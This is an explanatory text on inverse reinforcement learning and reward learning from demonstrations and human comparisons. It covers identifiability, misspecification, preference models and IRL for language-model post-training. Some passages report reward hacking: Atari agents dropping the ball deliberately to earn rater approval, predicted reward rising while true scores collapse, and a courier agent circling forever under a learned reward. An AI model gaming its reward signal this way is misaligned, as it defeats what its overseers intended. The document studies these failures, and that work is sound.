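In principle, comparing clips can reveal more about the reward than exact scores for whole attempts. A person could compare a single step with an empty clip, which has a return of zero. If they prefer the step with probability p, its reward is log(p / (1 − p)), so the learner could recover the reward for every possible step from such comparisons.

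Real experiments ask people to compare one piece of behavior with another, not a step with nothing. Christiano and colleagues, for example, showed people pairs of short clips. If both clips always have the same number of steps, adding a constant to the reward for every step raises both totals equally, so the choices don't change. Adding the constant is harmless when every attempt has the same length. But if finishing the task ends the attempt, a large enough constant makes never finishing earn more reward than finishing.

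### Why noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones

A perfectly reliable person who compares the courier's routes always prefers A to B and B to C, so the learner finds out the order of the routes but not the size of the gaps between them. A Boltzmann-rational person makes more mistakes when the returns are closer, so the learner can infer the gap from how often they choose each route. If they choose A over B 95.3% of the time, the difference in return is log(0.953 / 0.047), or 3.

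The size of the gaps between returns matters when outcomes are random. Suppose the courier can take route B for certain, or a shared taxi that is equally likely to follow route A or route C. Under the true returns of 6, 3 and −5, the taxi is worth 0.5 on average, so route B is better. Returns of 6, 0 and −5 put the routes in the same order but make the taxi better than B. An error-free ranking of the three routes therefore can't show whether B or the taxi is better. Error-free choices between random options would show this, because they determine returns up to a shift and a positive multiple.

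Error-free comparisons sometimes reveal the relative sizes of rewards. In one example from Skalse and colleagues, taking one action once is exactly as good as taking another action twice, which fixes the ratio between their rewards. In a different environment, where one step has a positive reward and all later steps have none, any positive number for that step gives the same ranking.

The advantage of noise depends heavily on people's errors following the Boltzmann formula and on the learner seeing each pair often enough to measure the error rate. In the courier example, a Boltzmann-rational person would choose C over B only once in about 3,000 comparisons, and C over A once in about 60,000. With a realistic number of comparisons, the learner would probably never see either mistake. It could infer that C is much worse, but not by how much. If the noise level is also unknown, the learner can't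 determine the overall scale of the reward, though this doesn't affect which policy is optimal.

### The courier on a map with a loop

Suppose people compare the courier's three routes so often that the learner knows exactly how much the returns differ. A's return is 3 higher than B's, and B's is 8 higher than C's. As with the courier's own choices, any weights of the form (−1, −3, 10) + t(2, 3, −1) fit this evidence. The learner may therefore settle on (1, 0, 9), which raises every return by 7.

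The error is harmless on a map with only these three routes. It is also potential shaping, with a potential of −7 at the start. On route A, four road steps each raise the potential by 2, bringing it to 1, and the delivery lowers it to zero. The potential also ends at zero on the other two routes.

If the courier can also circle a block in four road steps, each lap has a true reward of −4 but a reward of 4 under the learned weights. With γ = 0.99, circling forever has a learned return of 100, while delivering the parcel by route A has a learned return of less than 13. An agent trained on the learned reward would circle the block and never deliver the parcel, for a true return of −100.

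On the new map, the change in weights is no longer shaping. Without discounting, shaping must cancel out around any loop, because the potential returns to its starting value, but these weights add 8 to every lap. Asking people to compare routes could therefore reveal the error. They would prefer route A to the same route with an extra lap about 98% of the time. This would show that each road step has a reward of −1, so t must be zero and only the true weights remain.

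### When the ambiguity is harmless

Most of these sources are enough to find an optimal policy if the agent will work in the environment where the learner collected the evidence. Skalse and colleagues prove this for exact returns, for Boltzmann comparisons, and for the behaviour of optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators. The main exception is error-free comparisons, because they may not reveal how much better one option is than another.

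This result requires the agent to find an optimal policy under the learned reward, which reinforcement learning doesn't always do. Two rewards can have the same best policy but rank the other policies differently. For example, the weights (−1, −3, 0) also make route A the courier's best choice, but they rank route C, which doesn't deliver the parcel, above route B, which is muddy but does. The true reward ranks B above C, so the difference matters if the agent fails to learn route A.

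How much of the reward needs to be revealed also depends on the purpose of the learning. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that imitating a demonstrator doesn't require knowing their true motives. Understanding a person's preferences does, and people can have several different reasons for the same behaviour.

### Why a learned reward can fail in a new environment

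Redistribution is no longer harmless once the chances change. Suppose the courier can also cross by a bridge, for a guaranteed reward of 1, and a new timetable makes the ferry punctual 90% of the time. Under the true rewards of 6 and −2, the ferry is now worth 5.2 on average. Under the rewards of −10 and 14, which fitted the old behaviour equally well, it is worth −7.6. An agent trained on these rewards would take the bridge because the ferry had become more reliable.

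Skalse and colleagues prove that the learned reward can be wrong by any amount when an action's transition probabilities change. For any number we choose, some reward function fits the old evidence and gives the action that average reward in the new environment. For example, a reward of −125.5 when the ferry is on time and 129.5 when it is late gives the punctual ferry an average reward of −100. The theorem covers any evidence that can be calculated from each action's expected return, including all the demonstrations in the table.

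The theorem is about the worst case. A learner biased toward small or simple rewards would be unlikely to choose such extreme numbers. The problem disappears if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, because there is then nothing to redistribute.

Shaping can still cause problems in that case. The guarantee in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* applies when the added term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. If the reward depends only on the current state and action, the learner can include only the average of γΦ(s′) under the old transition probabilities. When those probabilities change, the average is wrong and the term no longer cancels. Rewards learned by adversarial IRL without its state-only restriction have this weakness.

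According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, earlier work showed that a reward transfers exactly to a broad range of new transition probabilities only if the learner knows it up to a constant. The learner can achieve this by collecting evidence in more than one environment or, under suitable conditions, by assuming that the reward depends only on the state.

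### Combining sources and environments

When two sources leave different aspects of the reward undetermined, combining them always reduces the ambiguity. In the courier example, the comparisons leave t unknown, but a single accurate score for route A determines it. The learned return of A is 6 + 7t, so a score of 6 means that t is zero. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result, but note that most sources leave similar aspects undetermined when the environment stays the same. Evidence from different environments is more promising.

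Each environment allows its own set of shaping changes, because shaping depends on where actions lead. Observing the same demonstrator, or demonstrators with the same reward, in two environments leaves only the changes that both allow. If the environments differ enough, the only remaining change is adding a constant to the reward. Researchers can check whether they do by combining the two sets of transition probabilities in one matrix and computing its rank.

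Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that passing this test isn't enough when data are limited. Their example has two states, and the demonstrators earn a reward of 1 in one of them. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action has a tiny effect. The environments pass the test, but the demonstrators act almost at random in both because their choices hardly matter. A reward with the opposite sign therefore fits their behavior nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in the rewarded state, an agent trained on that opposite reward tends to leave. The researchers propose replacing the pass-or-fail test with a measure of how different the environments are, based on the angles between their sets of shaping changes.

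A learner who can choose the environments needs fewer demonstrations. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first observes the demonstrator in each available environment, then repeatedly picks the environment where another demonstration would reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The paper proves that more demonstrations in these environments reduce only part of the loss in any given environment. The rest comes from parts of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal.

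They tested the method on random decision problems with 20 states, collecting 100 simulated demonstrations from a set of ten environments. They then measured the largest loss over 1,000 new environments:

| Method | Loss × 100, all ten training environments about equally different | Loss × 100, some similar and others very different |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
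| Taking turns first, then choosing | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Taking turns throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Using several environments made a large difference. Choosing them carefully helped much more when the set was uneven, because cycling through them then uses many demonstrations on environments that reveal little new. When the evidence came from only one environment, copying the demonstrator's actions transferred better than the learned reward in both tests (the last two rows). This weakens the usual argument for IRL, that a reward transfers better than a policy.

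In another test, Villin and colleagues used sets of 100 small mazes with three possible goals. Choosing mazes from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. The method often chose mazes in which every goal was blocked. The simulated demonstrator wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the reachable squares had the same reward.

The version that chose environments from the start did best, although the guarantee covers only the version that takes turns first. The problems were small, and the learner knew how noisy the demonstrator was. We don't yet know how well this works with people, who may not want exactly the same thing in every environment.

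Estimation errors can also carry over to a new environment. The usual approach is to learn a reward in the old environment and then plan with it in the new one. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) instead solves the equations for both environments together, and proves that this removes the main effect of errors from the old environment. A test in a sepsis treatment simulator supported the theory.

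### Choosing a reward when several still fit

Without more evidence, the learner has to choose among the rewards that remain. Most methods pick one more or less arbitrarily and treat it as correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing whatever has the smallest worst-case loss across all the rewards that fit the evidence. This worst-case loss also shows whether the evidence is good enough for the task.

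In one illustration, a simulated person called Alice assigns values to three kinds of object on a road. The learner has to estimate how much Alice prefers a driver who always steers right to one who always steers left. The true answer is 0.39. One demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories leave a range of possible answers from −0.62 to 1.02. The method chooses the middle, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary choice from the range could be wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the evidence doesn't establish which driver Alice prefers, and a single learned reward would not show this uncertainty.

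Planning for the worst case can lead to odd decisions, however. Suppose the courier's learner has only the comparisons and assumes that no weight is larger than 10 in size. Then t can be anything from 0 to about 4.3. The agent must decide whether to walk one lap of the block before taking route A, which would change the return by anything from −4 to about +30.7, depending on t. Skipping the lap could give up about 30.7, while taking it could lose only 4, so the cautious agent takes it. The agent loses 4, which is within the guarantee, but an arbitrary cap has led it to the wrong choice. Knowing that road steps can't have a positive reward would have been much more useful than the cap.

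In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), Lazzati and Metelli consider averaging over the rewards that fit the evidence. A simple average over all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others before the learner has seen any evidence. They correct this by averaging over a different set, which gives a simple formula. For an optimal demonstrator, the average reward is 1 for the demonstrator's action and 0 for any other action, in every state the demonstrator visited. For a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator, the average reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it.

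These formulas are easy to compute, but they mostly reward the agent for repeating what the demonstrator did. In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, the researchers reversed the effect of the arrow actions, so that "left" moved the agent right. The resulting policies still tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions where the demonstrator had taken them. That is reasonable if the demonstrator cared about the actions themselves, but not if the demonstrator, like a courier, cared about where they led. The logarithm is also the reward that adversarial IRL recovers without its state-only restriction, so averaging doesn't solve the transfer problem.

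## What goes wrong when people do not behave as the method assumes?

The ambiguity described in the previous section remains even when a method has a correct model of how people act. In practice, the model is always somewhat wrong, because people have habits, misjudge odds and put off unpleasant tasks. A learner then has to use the same behaviour to infer both what a person wants and how the person goes wrong in pursuing it.

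### What people want and how they err

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't separate a person's preferences from their skills and biases. They describe a person as a reward function R paired with a *planner* p, which contains all of the person's skills and biases and turns any reward function into a policy. A pair is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

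Even then, every reward function fits. For any R, some planner turns it into π, such as one that produces π whatever the reward is. Suppose the courier takes route A every day. Here are four explanations:

| How the courier plans | What the courier wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the best route | Road −1, mud −3, delivery +10 |
| Takes the worst route | Road +1, mud +3, delivery −10 |
| Takes route A regardless | Nothing (all weights are zero) |
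| Takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the courier in fact takes, 0 for any other |

In the second row, the courier hates delivering parcels but always chooses the worst action for avoiding it. Watching the courier on other maps wouldn't rule this out, because always choosing the worst action under the reversed reward produces the same behavior on every map as always choosing the best action under the true reward.

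The possible harm is large. Using a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy a machine adopts, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss. Behaviour is compatible with every reward function, so it can't rule out that one.

The usual remedy for results like this is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

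1. Given any compatible pair, a very short program can apply the planner to the reward and output the policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a few more lines of code produce the explanations in the last two rows of the table.
3. Those explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

A minus sign takes very little code, so if a sensible explanation has a short program, the version with both the planner and the reward reversed has one too.

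To complete the argument, they have to show that the explanation people would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture this but don't prove it. A reasonable planner has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so the policy alone doesn't determine which planner they would call reasonable. The argument also depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the reasonable pair has the shortest program. But even without the conjecture, the reversed pair is enough to show that simplicity can't determine whether the courier likes or hates deliveries.

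### Adding assumptions about people

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about rationality and desire that don't come from observation alone. They suggest looking for the smallest set that would let a learner infer the rest.

One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and expect to win because of the cards, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because of his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, yet both explain the call. Knowing whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's confidence would show which reward is right. That requires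 knowing what the parts of Alice's reasoning represent, which is hard for a computer program and much harder for a brain.

The modest assumption that people mostly act to get what they want is enough to exclude the reversed courier. The methods in the earlier sections assume much more, and researchers have tried to weaken that stronger assumption in two ways. Some build known biases into the model. Skalse and Abate cite work on demonstrators who discount the future hyperbolically, giving extra weight to the immediate present, and on demonstrators who are sensitive to risk. Others learn the planner from data. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps in 2019, but concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties.

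A bias can even be useful if the learner models it correctly. Suppose each road step has a reward of −1, and the courier can take route A or stay at home for a return of zero. A courier without biases sets out if a delivery is worth at least 4. Now suppose the courier counts everything after the first step at half its value. Setting out then requires

−1 + ½(−3 + d) ≥ 0, and so d ≥ 5

A learner that accounts for this bias learns more from seeing the courier leave home than it would if the courier were unbiased. A learner that doesn't account for it can infer the wrong value. If a delivery is worth 4.5, the biased courier stays at home, and the learner infers that the delivery is worth at most 4.

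Chan and colleagues (2021) tested many models from behavioural psychology. Skalse and Abate report that a wrong model of the demonstrator could cause large errors in the reward, but the errors shrank as the model became more accurate. So although Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out learning with no assumptions about the planner, a learner can still benefit from assumptions that are only partly right.

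### How wrong can the model be?

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors in the model of the demonstrator are harmless. An error is harmless by the weaker of the paper's two standards if the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and by the stronger if both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

| What the method assumes about the demonstrator | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
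|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, provided the best actions in each state are the most frequent | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong noise level |

The middle row is encouraging because a method that assumes Boltzmann-rationality can tolerate many patterns of mistakes. For example, it still finds the right optimal policies if the courier takes the best turning 40% of the time and each of two others 30% of the time, however bad those two are. But it fails if the courier habitually takes a wrong turning more often than the right one.

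None of the three methods is guaranteed to work if the learner assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong transition probabilities. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, contrary to what they expected in 2022. They measure the distance between two rewards after removing the effects of potential shaping, redistribution and scale. A distance of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that if the discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance between the learned and true rewards can be as large as 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two adjusted rewards.

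The proof uses potential shaping. Suppose the demonstrator's discount factor is γ₂ but the learner assumes γ₁. If a reward r explains the behaviour under the learner's model, then so does

r + k(γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

for any potential Φ and any number k, because the added term is shaping with discount γ₁. We can rewrite that term as

k(γ₂Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) + k(γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′)

The part with γ₂ in the bracket is shaping under the demonstrator's discount factor, so it doesn't change how policies rank. But k(γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) is a real reward or penalty for entering certain states. Since k can be any size, this part can outweigh r, and changing the sign of k reverses it. The learner's evidence therefore fits two rewards that rank policies in nearly opposite orders. The true reward can't be close to both, so it is about 0.5 or more away from at least one of them.

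For example, suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.91, and the learned reward includes shaping with a potential of −1,000 at a bridge. Arriving at the bridge then adds −900 to the reward, and leaving it on the next step adds 1,000. At a discount of 0.9, the two cancel. At 0.91, they add up to −900 + 910 = 10 per crossing, as much as a delivery, so an agent would gain by walking back and forth over the bridge.

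A small error in the transition probabilities can do the same through redistribution. Rewards of 500 for a punctual ferry and −500 for a late one average 0 if 50% of ferries are on time and 10 if 51% are.

Like the extreme ferry rewards in the previous section, these are worst cases. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problem, as long as the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. But discount factors are uncertain in practice, because published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

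Their other main result is a proof that two rewards can rank policies in nearly opposite orders and still lead to almost the same behaviour. This holds for any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann and maximum-causal-entropy models. The construction starts with a reward under which every policy earns the same return, then adjusts it slightly in some direction or in the opposite one. The two adjusted rewards rank policies in opposite orders, but the behaviour hardly changes. The result is less worrying than it looks because the demonstrator in this construction has very little at stake. The distance measure ignores the size of the differences in return, so it counts a mistake about a faint preference as much as a mistake about a strong one.

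### Do people compare clips by adding up rewards?

Learning from comparisons also depends on a model of people. The usual one assumes that they tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead prefer the clip with less *regret*, which measures how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. If actions have certain outcomes, then

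regret = V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the best return available from a state. The chance of preferring clip 1 is a logistic function of clip 2's regret minus clip 1's.

Suppose the courier starts four road steps from the customer, where V* is 6. One clip shows two steps towards the customer, and the other shows two steps away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people choose each clip half the time. The best return from the end of the first clip is 8, so its regret is 6 − (−2 + 8) = 0. The best return from the end of the second is 4, so its regret is 6 − (−2 + 4) = 4. The regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much more realistic.

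Knox and colleagues give another example, in which one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car that avoids crashing but gets scraped. Only the scrape is penalised within its clip, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the clip of the car about to crash. The two models agree when both clips start in the same place and run to the end of the task, provided each action has only one possible outcome. The choice of model therefore matters most for short clips.

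When outcomes are random, regret is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps, where V*(s) is the best expected return from state s and Q*(s, a) is the best expected return after taking action a there. By this definition, buying a lottery ticket that loses money on average is a mistake even if the ticket wins.

To test the models on people, Knox and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was to drive a delivery van across a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and ordinary steps cost one or two. Participants learned these amounts, practised driving, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After the researchers removed people who had misunderstood the task, 1,812 choices from 50 people remained.

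| Model | Average prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Always predicts 50% | 0.69 |
| Summed reward | 0.62 |
| Regret | 0.57 |

The regret model predicted the choices better, but neither model predicted them well. A loss of 0.62 is roughly what a model would get by giving every actual choice a probability of 54%, and 0.57 corresponds to 57%. In a more direct test using pairs whose total rewards differed by a fixed amount, people still tended to prefer the clip that ended in a better position relative to its start. The summed-reward model cannot explain this preference.

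The researchers then learned rewards from the same choices. With about 20 to 90 choices, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both always led to one. The test was fair to the summed-reward model because the researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help it. Without those pairs, the policy it led to did worse than one that acted at random.

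Knox and colleagues also prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited choices determine a reward with the right optimal policies. If people choose by summed reward, this can fail in three cases:

- **People never make mistakes.** Suppose a task can end in one step with a reward of −10, or in two steps with −4 each. Two steps are better, at −8. If the rewards were −6 each, one step would be better. People comparing single steps would make the same choices in both situations. (The shared taxi in the previous section is a version of this problem with random outcomes.)
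- **Attempts can have different lengths.** This is the previous section's problem of a constant added to every step, which can make never finishing the best policy. In Knox and colleagues' grid tasks, the summed-reward model performed catastrophically unless they added a workaround.
- **Clips are one step long.** The discount factor has no effect on these choices, so the learner can't tell how people value later rewards. RLHF usually treats a language model's whole answer as one step. This is harmless if the task ends with the answer, but not if the answer is one turn in a longer conversation.

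The regret model also has problems. It assumes people can recognise good behaviour, which is doubtful in tasks they don't understand. It is also harder to use. Regret depends on the best policy for each candidate reward, so in principle the learner has to plan again after every update. Knox and colleagues avoided this by approximating V* and Q* with a prepared set of policies. Their participants had also learned the true reward in dollars, but people judging a backflip have no such figures.

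If people choose by regret but the method assumes they choose by summed reward, it learns the advantage and uses it as a reward. This happens because a clip's regret is minus the sum of its advantages, so the two models have the same formula with advantages in place of rewards. Adversarial IRL without its state-only restriction makes a similar substitution, and in both cases the learned reward transfers poorly to new environments for this reason.

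In 2023, Hejna and colleagues used this connection to introduce contrastive preference learning. Because the soft advantage is the logarithm of the policy's action probability, the method can fit a policy directly to people's choices without learning a reward first. In 2025, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried changing people's behavior instead of the model, and found that training participants or rewording the question could make their choices fit a chosen model more closely.

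### Which scoring errors average out?

For scores, the least-squares formula shows which errors matter. If each score is the true return plus an error η, the difference between the learned and true weights is

(Σ μ(hᵢ) μ(hᵢ)ᵀ)⁻¹ Σ μ(hᵢ) ηᵢ

Purely random errors cancel in the second sum as the number of scores grows, but errors that depend on what happened in the attempt do not. The simulated judges in the SBIRL experiments mostly made random or rounding errors, so those experiments provide little evidence about the effects of systematic errors.

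Whether drift in a judge's scores biases the learned reward depends on the order in which the judge sees the attempts. Suppose a judge becomes stricter during the day. If the attempts come in random order, each kind of attempt loses the same amount on average, and the regression can estimate this loss as a constant. If the judge scores attempts while the agent is training, the later attempts are also the better ones. The growing strictness then hides part of the improvement, and the learner undervalues whatever the agent has begun to do well.

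Anchoring works in a similar way. Suppose each score is a mixture of the judge's real opinion and the previous score:

score = (1 − a) × true return + a × previous score

When attempts are scored in random order, the previous score is the same on average for every kind of attempt. All the weights are multiplied by 1 − a, which doesn't change the best policy, and a constant absorbs the rest. If good attempts tend to follow other good attempts, the previous score depends on the kind of attempt being scored, and the error no longer cancels. Shuffling the attempts before scoring is an easy precaution against both problems.

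Shuffling doesn't help with a judge who looks only at how an attempt ended. Suppose the judge gives 10 to any route that delivers the parcel and 0 to any other. Routes A, B and C get 10, 10 and 0, and the fitted weights are exactly (0, 0, 10), which give the agent no reason to avoid mud. The data can't reveal this error, because the weights fit every score perfectly. A thousand more scores from this judge would only strengthen the evidence for the same weights.

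### Doing better than the demonstrator

A learner that copies a flawed demonstrator usually inherits the flaws. Researchers have tried to avoid this by adding evidence about which behaviour is better or worse.

Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, add failed demonstrations. Their method starts from maximum-causal-entropy IRL and matches the feature sums of the successful demonstrations as usual. It then adds a second set of weights to the reward:

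(agent's feature sums − feature sums of the failures) / λ

If the agent accumulates more of a feature than the failures did, the extra weight on that feature is positive and pushes the agent further away from them. If the agent and the failures accumulate similar amounts, the extra weight is close to zero, so a partial failure doesn't discourage what went right. The method starts with a large λ, so the failures have almost no effect at first, and gradually lowers it.

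For a courier who takes route A, a failed trip along route C adds weights proportional to (2, −1, 1). These weights reward deliveries and penalise mud, which weights learned from the successes alone may not do. They also reward road steps, so failures reduce the ambiguity but do not remove it.

The method did better than ordinary IRL in simulated navigation and in a simulated factory. In one navigation test, the successful demonstrations showed only how to reach a target and the failures showed only collisions. The learner avoided collisions better than the successful demonstrations did. In another test, failures from five starting positions helped even when there were successes from 2,000.

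The evidence from a real robot is weaker. Shiarlis and colleagues recorded an expert driving a telepresence robot politely around people 47 times and, for safety, staged 59 rude drives in a simulator. They had no true reward to test against, so they fitted one reward to each set, treated the two rewards as the truth, and generated new demonstrations from them. The method did well in this test, but they did not use it to drive the robot.

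T-REX, which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in 2019, ranks the demonstrations instead of dividing them into successes and failures. It trains a neural reward on pairs of demonstrations with the Bradley–Terry loss, then trains an agent on that reward. Suppose three demonstrators deliver a parcel in ten, eight and six road steps. An agent that matches their average takes eight steps. The ranking shows that fewer steps are better, so an agent that plans with the learned reward can find the four-step route that none of them took. On simulated robots and Atari games, T-REX often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. This depends on the trend continuing beyond the demonstrations. If the better demonstrators also happened to cross more mud, the agent could learn to cross as much mud as possible.

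*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combines demonstrations with pairwise choices. The agent first imitates an expert's games, then learns from choices that people or a simulated judge make between short clips, as in Christiano and colleagues' method. Some versions also add automatic comparisons in which a clip from the expert is always preferred to an early clip from the agent.

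The table gives average game scores with a simulated judge, 6,800 comparisons and the automatic ones:

| Game | Demonstrator | Agent trained on learned reward | Agent trained on true reward, with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
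| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The agent beat the demonstrator's average in Pong, Enduro and Breakout, but its Breakout results varied a lot, and Ibarz and colleagues count only the other two as superhuman. It fell far short of the demonstrator in several other games. With about 1,000 comparisons, it still beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games, and adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level. Demonstrations mattered most where rewards are hard to find by exploring. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned only from comparisons made no progress.

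Poor demonstrations could hold the agent back. In Enduro, an agent that learned from comparisons alone scored 1,600, more than the 1,200 in the table. In Breakout, the demonstrator never tunnelled behind the wall of bricks, and the automatic comparisons made the agent worse because those demonstrations were the standard.

The study also used human raters, who gave the wrong answer in 5% to 10% of comparisons. When Ibarz and colleagues added random errors at that rate to the simulated judge's choices, performance hardly changed in most games but fell sharply in Montezuma's Revenge. Raters did more damage when their preferences consistently differed from the game's own scoring. In Pong and Breakout, the rater favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball, whether or not it scored. The agent sometimes dropped the ball on purpose so that it could make an easy hit when play restarted. In Montezuma's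 Revenge, the rater penalised dying, which the game doesn't, and the agent became passive.

The learned rewards also had loopholes that appeared only under heavy optimisation. Ibarz and colleagues froze reward networks from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose sharply as the real score collapsed. When the judge kept comparing clips throughout training, the new comparisons corrected such behaviour soon after it appeared, and the score dropped only temporarily.

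## Can demonstrations replace preference labels for language models?

Before RLHF, developers fine-tune most language models on demonstrations, which are answers that experts wrote. These demonstrations usually play no part in the reward, which is learned from people's choices between answers. If a reward learned from demonstrations worked as well, developers wouldn't need preference labels.

Replacing preference labels with demonstrations would not always save money. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Demonstrations are likely to be cheaper when they already exist, as with popular answers on question-and-answer websites, or when a stronger model can write them.

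### An answer as a sequence of actions

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Sun and van der Schaar describe this as a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. If the state is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is". Each action leads to a single, known next state, so the learner can generate any number of attempts without a simulator. An expert's written answer is a demonstration, and the reward is the only part of the process that is missing.

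Supervised fine-tuning makes each token of the expert's answer more probable, given the prompt and the expert's earlier tokens. This is behavioural cloning, with text as the state and the next token as the label. The model always continues the expert's text in training, but in use it continues its own text, including any mistakes.

Sun and van der Schaar cite a classic result on how such mistakes can accumulate. If a model that imitates an expert errs on a fraction ε of steps in the states the expert visits, its expected number of errors over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε. If it had the same error rate in the states it reaches itself, the number would grow only in proportion to Tε. For a 500-token answer and an error rate of 0.1%, T²ε is 250 and Tε is 0.5.

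The larger figure is probably too pessimistic for text, where many next words are acceptable. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) also cites newer theory in which the guarantee for copying doesn't weaken as the task gets longer. That theory assumes training minimises the fine-tuning loss exactly, which isn't possible for a large neural network.

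### What a reward could add

A reward learned from the same answers could rank new ones. The model could write 16 answers to a question and show the user the one with the highest reward. Developers could also use the reward to train the model on its own output, so that it learns from the states it will reach.

This kind of training usually includes a penalty for moving too far from a starting model, π₀. With x for the prompt, y for a whole answer and β for the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

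π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This is the maximum-entropy model again, except that answers start with the probabilities π₀ gives them instead of equal ones. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. To make the expert answers as probable as possible, the learner follows the gradient

(1/β) × [average of ∇r over expert answers − average of ∇r over the model's answers]

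This is observed minus expected, as with the courier, and the model's own samples provide an estimate of the second average, as in guided cost learning.

Zeng and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning has the same objective here as fine-tuning, with the added condition that the policy must be optimal for some reward. If the reward can be any function, this condition has no effect, because the reward β log(π/π₀) makes any policy π optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning might still do better than fine-tuning if the reward has a simpler form than the policy, if judging an answer is easier than writing one, or if training on text the model generates helps.

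The two approaches can also fail differently. Suppose half the experts answer a medical question in two blunt sentences and the other half write a long, gentle letter. Fine-tuning heavily penalises a model that gives either style a very low probability, so a model that can't reproduce both well may produce awkward mixtures. Adversarial training can penalise those mixtures and allow the model to use only one style. In theory this reduces variety, but it doesn't have to. Wulfmeier and colleagues studied IRL for language models in 2024, and Zeng and colleagues, including Wulfmeier, report that IRL on a fixed set of answers kept the output diverse while maximising task performance.

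### Telling expert answers from the model's

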